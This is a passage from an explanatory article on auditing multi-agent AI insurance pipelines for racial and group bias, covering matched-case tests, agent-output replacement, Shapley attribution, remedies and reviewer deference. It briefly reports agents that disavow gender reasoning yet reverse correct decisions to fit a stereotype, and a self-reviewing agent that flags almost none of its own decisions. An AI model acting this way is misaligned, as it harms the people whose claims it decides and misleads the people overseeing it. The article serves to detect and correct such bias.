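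Finding no gap means little unless the auditor also reports the smallest gap the test could have found. Ferrara calculates the smallest detectable disparity for a group of a given size and calls the range below it a "no-power zone". With 300 people in each group and a pass rate of 80% in one of them, a test can reliably detect only gaps of about ten percentage points or more. An insurer with few customers from a minority group should report that limit instead of a pass.

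### What the handoffs reveal together

Tests of outcomes may not identify the information behind a gap. The auditor can train a model on past cases to predict group membership from everything the agents passed on, and then measure its accuracy on cases it hasn't seen. Comparing this result with three others makes it easier to interpret:

- The auditor shuffles the group labels and trains the model again, to see how well it does by chance.
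- The auditor uses each handoff separately. If all of them together predict group much better than any one does, the proxy lies in a combination, as with the two flags that revealed group only when a rule compared them.
- The auditor uses only the customer's original file. If the handoffs predict group better than the file does, an agent has probably added outside data or made a clue easier to use.

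As with single variables, successfully predicting a person's group doesn't establish discrimination. Ferrara's "Equal Treatment Inspector" tests for it more directly, by predicting group from how much each input contributed to each decision rather than from the inputs themselves. If its predictions are more accurate than chance, the decision model uses its inputs differently for different groups. Ferrara developed this method for single models with a fixed list of inputs. Using it on agents that read and write paragraphs remains a proposal.

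### Matched cases, run more than once

In a matched test, the auditor runs two versions of a case through the entire pipeline, differing only in a trait that signals group membership. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, did this in a simulation of triage for hospital beds after a disaster. The paired patients were medically identical but differed in one trait, such as nationality, religion or phone brand. A single agent gave the two patients different outcomes in 6.9% of 1,152 pairs, and a pipeline of nine agents did so in 6.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance, as its confidence interval runs from 2.8 percentage points lower for the pipeline to 1.2 points higher.

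Arslan attributes every unequal pair to the trait, but agents can also give different answers to identical cases. If two identical claims each have an 80% chance of payment within a day, their results will differ in 32% of paired runs. If changing the name instead moves the chances to 90% and 70%, the results will differ in 34% of runs, so counting mismatches would almost completely hide the 20-point bias.

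The auditor should run each version several times, compare the average results and record which version did better. Some pairs should be identical, to measure how much results vary by chance. Arslan reports no identical pairs, so readers can't separate bias from noise in the simulation, and its two percentages don't show whether splitting the decision increased or reduced bias.

### Replacing one agent's output

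If the tests find a gap, the auditor can look for its cause by changing what one agent passed on and rerunning every later step. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on networks of five agents that predicted income, reoffending or hospital readmission for 1,000 people in each of three datasets. The researchers replaced an agent's answer with a crude stereotype, "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, and compared the later decisions with those in ordinary runs. They also compared ordinary runs with one another, because some models changed many decisions without any interference.

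Chains of agents were among the arrangements most sensitive to replacing one agent's answer, and replacements near the end of the chain generally had the largest effect. With one Gemma model, replacing the first agent's answer changed 17% of later decisions, and replacing the fourth agent's changed 30%. Networks in which agents saw several others' answers and then voted were more stable.

A comparison of group averages would have missed some of these effects. With another Gemma model, a replacement near the end of the chain changed up to 20% of final decisions but hardly changed the equal-opportunity gap, because the changes largely cancelled out within the groups. An auditor should therefore count the individual decisions that change as well as measure the change in the gap.

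For an insurer, the useful replacement is usually a better output, such as an intake record that trained staff prepared from the same documents. If this shrinks the gap by more than the gap varies between ordinary runs, the intake agent contributed to it. A second replay should insert another ordinary output from the same agent, because any replacement can change later agents' decisions, whatever it contains. Chataigner and colleagues found that random answers also changed many of one model's decisions, but with little tendency towards the stereotype.

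The experiment differs from an insurance pipeline in that all five agents used the same model and did the same task, and the inserted bias was blatant. The experiment shows that replaying can trace an effect through a network, but not how large such effects would be among specialised agents that pass on subtler errors.

### When to repeat the audit

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend auditing at least quarterly, and after a vendor's update, a threshold change or a marked shift in who applies. For agents, a new prompt or route should also trigger an audit. A storm can justify one as well, because it brings different claimants and more work for reviewers.

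Many insurers won't have 6,500 new claims from each group every quarter. They can keep a fixed set of matched cases and past claims, run each new version of the pipeline on it before that version goes live, and compare the results with the previous version's. The end-to-end test can then cover a longer period, with a separate result for each version.

### Dividing a gap among the stages

The adverse impact ratios of successive gates multiply, so their logarithms add, and an auditor can use the logarithms to calculate each gate's share of the overall gap. Three gates at 0.90 give an overall ratio of 0.73, and each accounts for a third of the gap (ln 0.90 = −0.105, out of a total of −0.316). If the ratios are instead 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the overall ratio is still about 0.73, but the gates account for 16%, 33% and 51% of the gap. A gate that favours the disadvantaged group has a ratio above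 1 and offsets part of the gap.

The Michigan study offers a rough check on this arithmetic. Screeners sent reports about Black children to investigation 8% more often than reports about white children at the same risk. Investigators then placed Black children in foster care 50% more often. The screeners' share of the gap is about 16%, which is the logarithm of 1.08 divided by the sum of the logarithms of 1.08 and 1.50. Using more careful methods, Baron and colleagues estimated that share at 13–19%.

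These shares show where a gap appears, which may not be where it began. If a summarising agent leaves out the tenant's explanation for a late claim and the fraud check then flags her, the calculation assigns the whole effect to the fraud check. Replaying the case with the explanation restored would trace the effect to the summary.

When agents interact like this, the auditor can replace them in different combinations. Suppose the share of claims paid within a week is 12 percentage points lower for group B than for group A.

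| Outputs replaced with staff records | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 12 points |
| Summary only | 4 points |
| Fraud check only | 6 points |
| Both | 2 points |

Replacing the summary first removes 8 points, and then replacing the fraud check removes 2 more. In the opposite order, replacing the fraud check removes 6 points and replacing the summary removes 4. The averages, which are the Shapley values, are 6 points for the summary and 4 for the fraud check. The other 2 points of the gap come from elsewhere. Replacing only one agent at a time would give contributions of 8 and 6 points, which add up to more than the whole 12-point gap.

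The number of combinations to test for Shapley values doubles with each added agent. A system with seven agents, like Allianz's, has 128 combinations of original and replaced agents. Running 1,000 claims ten times through each would take 1.28 million runs. Testing only the original system and the seven versions with one agent replaced would take 80,000. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on planning, office, research and coding tasks. Changing one agent at a time often ranked the agents similarly and used between about a half and a twelfth as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

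Changing one agent at a time takes fewer tests, but it failed when agents duplicated each other's work. On the office tasks, two agents had the same role, so changing only one made little difference. If two agents in a claims pipeline both ignore handwritten notes, repairing either one may leave the gap unchanged, and an auditor could wrongly clear both. Wu and colleagues found the opposite problem in one of their systems, where three biased agents together had almost twice the effect that separate tests suggested. A reasonable compromise is to test every agent separately, then test combinations of those that share a model, a role or a data source.

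The results also depend on how the auditor removes or changes an agent. Lu and colleagues found that when agents are deleted, most of the credit goes to those the system can't run without, such as a coordinator. Replacing an agent's underlying model spreads the credit more widely. An insurer should test the change it is considering.

Asking a language model to predict how the system would behave without one agent takes little compute but is unreliable. On the planning tasks, these predictions disagreed with real reruns in 30–52% of cases. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes calculating each agent's contribution from the recorded messages instead, without a rerun. That could help when a vendor has withdrawn an old model. But auditors can't establish from these messages alone what would have happened if an agent had written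 something else.

Researchers have tested parts of this approach separately. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) used Shapley values to measure how much each module of an agent contributes to its performance, and *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) used them to measure how much each of a model's inputs contributes to unfairness between groups. Dividing a racial gap among the agents of an insurance pipeline would combine these methods, but no published study appears to have done so.

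### Comparing remedies

The earlier example of handwritten invoices shows how remedies differ. The intake agent wrongly marks 200 of group B's 1,000 claims as complex, and the insurer pays marked claims more slowly.

| Remedy | A paid within a week | B paid within a week | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | |
| Teach the intake agent to read handwriting | 80% | 80% | The vendor may have to do the work |
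| Send a random 30% of claims to the slow route | 75% | 75% | 70% of complex claims escape closer checks |
| Speed up B's marked claims until the totals match | 80% | 80% | Decisions depend on group |
| Remove the marking step | 90% | 90% | All complex claims escape closer checks |

Repairing the intake agent is clearly best here, because it removes the error and leaves everyone else's treatment unchanged. Correcting an early step can also reduce disparities at later steps. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) examines a risk model that helps staff decide which reports to investigate. The model reduced racial disparities in those decisions and in later decisions to open a case and to remove a child from home. Correcting an early step won't always have this effect, because a later step can add its own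 disparity.

The insurer can use random routing without knowing why the agent misreads claims. It suits choosing between equally good queues or allocating limited places fairly, but using it to replace a useful check is expensive. In the example, it also closes the gap partly by slowing group A's payments, which helps nobody.

The correction for group B equalizes the totals but doesn't reach the right people. To match group A, the insurer would have to pay 65% of B's marked claims within a week. It would still pay B's wrongly marked claims more slowly than A's simple claims, 90% of which it pays within a week, and it would pay B's complex claims faster than A's. In pricing, the discrimination-free formula avoids part of this problem because it sets each price without using the customer's own group.

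Neither kind of correction reaches someone who dropped out earlier. In further work on foster care, *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues found that earlier discrimination by screeners meaningfully affected policies designed to equalise final placement rates. An insurer that adjusts its last step should therefore calculate the adjustment from data on everyone who applied or claimed.

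Removing an agent is simple and can save money, but the agent may have been doing something useful. Lu and colleagues scored a medical system on diagnosis and ethics. Replacing the models behind three agents raised the ethics score by four percentage points without reducing diagnostic accuracy, while removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. An insurer should try a different model in the same role before deleting the role.

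Some insurers can't change the agents they buy but control how the pipeline combines the agents' scores. Hsu and colleagues used automated trial and error to find a single set of weights for all users that improved both the total benefit and its distribution between groups. On three public datasets and one artificial one, with simulated differences in preferences, this method gave more equal results than random search, though the average benefit fell slightly in one dataset.

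The insurer should find out which group it is treating wrongly before it equalises treatment. In Michigan, the racial gap in foster care placement was concentrated among high-risk children, for whom earlier research had found that placement improved later outcomes. Baron and colleagues estimated that lowering placement rates for Black children to match those for white children could widen the racial gap in adult convictions by 10%, so the higher placement rate may have been closer to the right one.

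Auditors also have to choose whether to require fairness at every stage or only at the end. In *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) found that a selection process could often come close to fairness at each stage while losing little precision. That supports trying to repair the separate steps, even though the final outcome remains the main test.

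A repair also does nothing for past customers. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend re-evaluating earlier job candidates once an employer discovers bias. An insurer could use its log to find claims that the faulty agent handled and reopen those the agent refused or underpaid.

### Cost and protected data

The reruns are the most obvious expense. Madigan and colleagues needed about 48,000 model calls to test 20 three-agent systems, each on fewer than 800 people. An insurer can limit the cost by starting with its existing records and rerunning only the steps that follow the agent it replaces. Independent review of refused claims may well cost more than the computing because it requires trained people. That is a fair reason to review only a sample of those claims, but a weak reason to skip the end-to-end comparison, which mostly uses data the insurer already holds.

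Small insurers may also have too little data for a reliable audit, a problem that money alone won't solve. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that several auditors of the same language model share the cost of queries and exchange summary statistics instead of individual records. Insurers that use the same vendor's agent could do something similar. A participant working with the vendor could submit invented figures to make the model look fair, and the paper proposes a method to resist this. Pooling would help test the shared agent, but each insurer would still have to test its own pipeline.

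Customers may reasonably object to an insurer holding data on their race. Leong and colleagues describe three policies: give everyone in the company access, restrict access to certain staff, or keep the data away from modellers entirely. Under the last policy, the company either does no testing or has a consultant or a separate internal team do it. They warn that this policy makes fair outcomes harder to achieve, because modellers can't check their choices as they work.

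A separate team seems the better compromise for auditing agents. It can hold the race data, link it to the log and return only group results, so the race data never enters a prompt. The team also needs the log itself, because summaries from each vendor would hide combinations of handoffs.

Errors in race data can also hide disparities from an audit. In the foster care records, investigators recorded a different race from the one the child reported in 8–9% of cases, and these errors hid about 24% of the disparity in placements. Estimating race from names and addresses could produce larger errors. The insurer could check its estimates by asking a sample of customers to volunteer their race, though those who answer may differ from those who don't.

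### Secret models and legal risk

Vendors often refuse to disclose how their models work, but much of the audit can proceed anyway because a replay requires an agent's inputs and outputs, not its code. The insurer still needs permission to run tests, notice of updates and access to old versions.

Experience in hiring suggests that a legal duty on the vendor's customer alone won't secure this. New York City requires employers to commission annual bias audits of automated hiring tools but places no duty on vendors, which can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research finding that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. They propose contracts that specify who must repair each kind of bias, by when and at whose expense. A small insurer may have little power to demand such terms, so regulators may have to require them.

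Lawyers may also worry that an audit will create evidence for a plaintiff, or that a repair will itself be disparate treatment. Both risks are real, but measuring outcomes by group is different from giving an agent the customer's group, and a repair that applies to everyone is much safer than separate thresholds for each group. Before the audit starts, the insurer should involve lawyers and write down its outcome measures and thresholds, so that nobody can choose them to suit the result.

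### Reviewers who defer to the system

Insurers often rely on a reviewer at the end of a pipeline to catch errors. In Arslan's simulation, an agent that reviewed its own decisions flagged well under 1% of them, while a separate reviewing agent flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule it was checking. A higher flag rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors were caught, but an agent that flags almost none of its own decisions is a poor safeguard.

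The separate reviewer was less useful when it had too much work. With unlimited capacity, it reviewed every unequal outcome, but when it could handle only one case per turn, it reviewed 66% of them. It caught a similar share of the unequal outcomes it reviewed at both capacities, so the main problem was the ones it didn't review. Coverage rose to 92% when the reviewer gave priority to denials and to decisions that mentioned a protected trait. These percentages come from only a few dozen unequal pairs and one model.

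Auditors who prioritize cases that mention a protected trait could also miss discrimination by proxy. Chataigner and colleagues found agents that explicitly rejected reasoning about gender but still reversed a correct decision to match a gender stereotype, by treating the same evidence, such as education, as sufficient for men and insufficient for women. Auditors should therefore review a random sample of ordinary cases along with the ones that look risky.

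Human reviewers may defer for a different reason, because they see only the system's summary and recommendation. At the end of Allianz's pipeline, an audit agent sends a summary to a staff member. An insurer can measure deference by placing test files with known errors in the queue and counting the errors that reviewers catch. It can also ask reviewers to decide a random sample of real claims from the original documents before they see the recommendation. If reviewers reach different decisions when they see the recommendation first, their approval is not an independent check.
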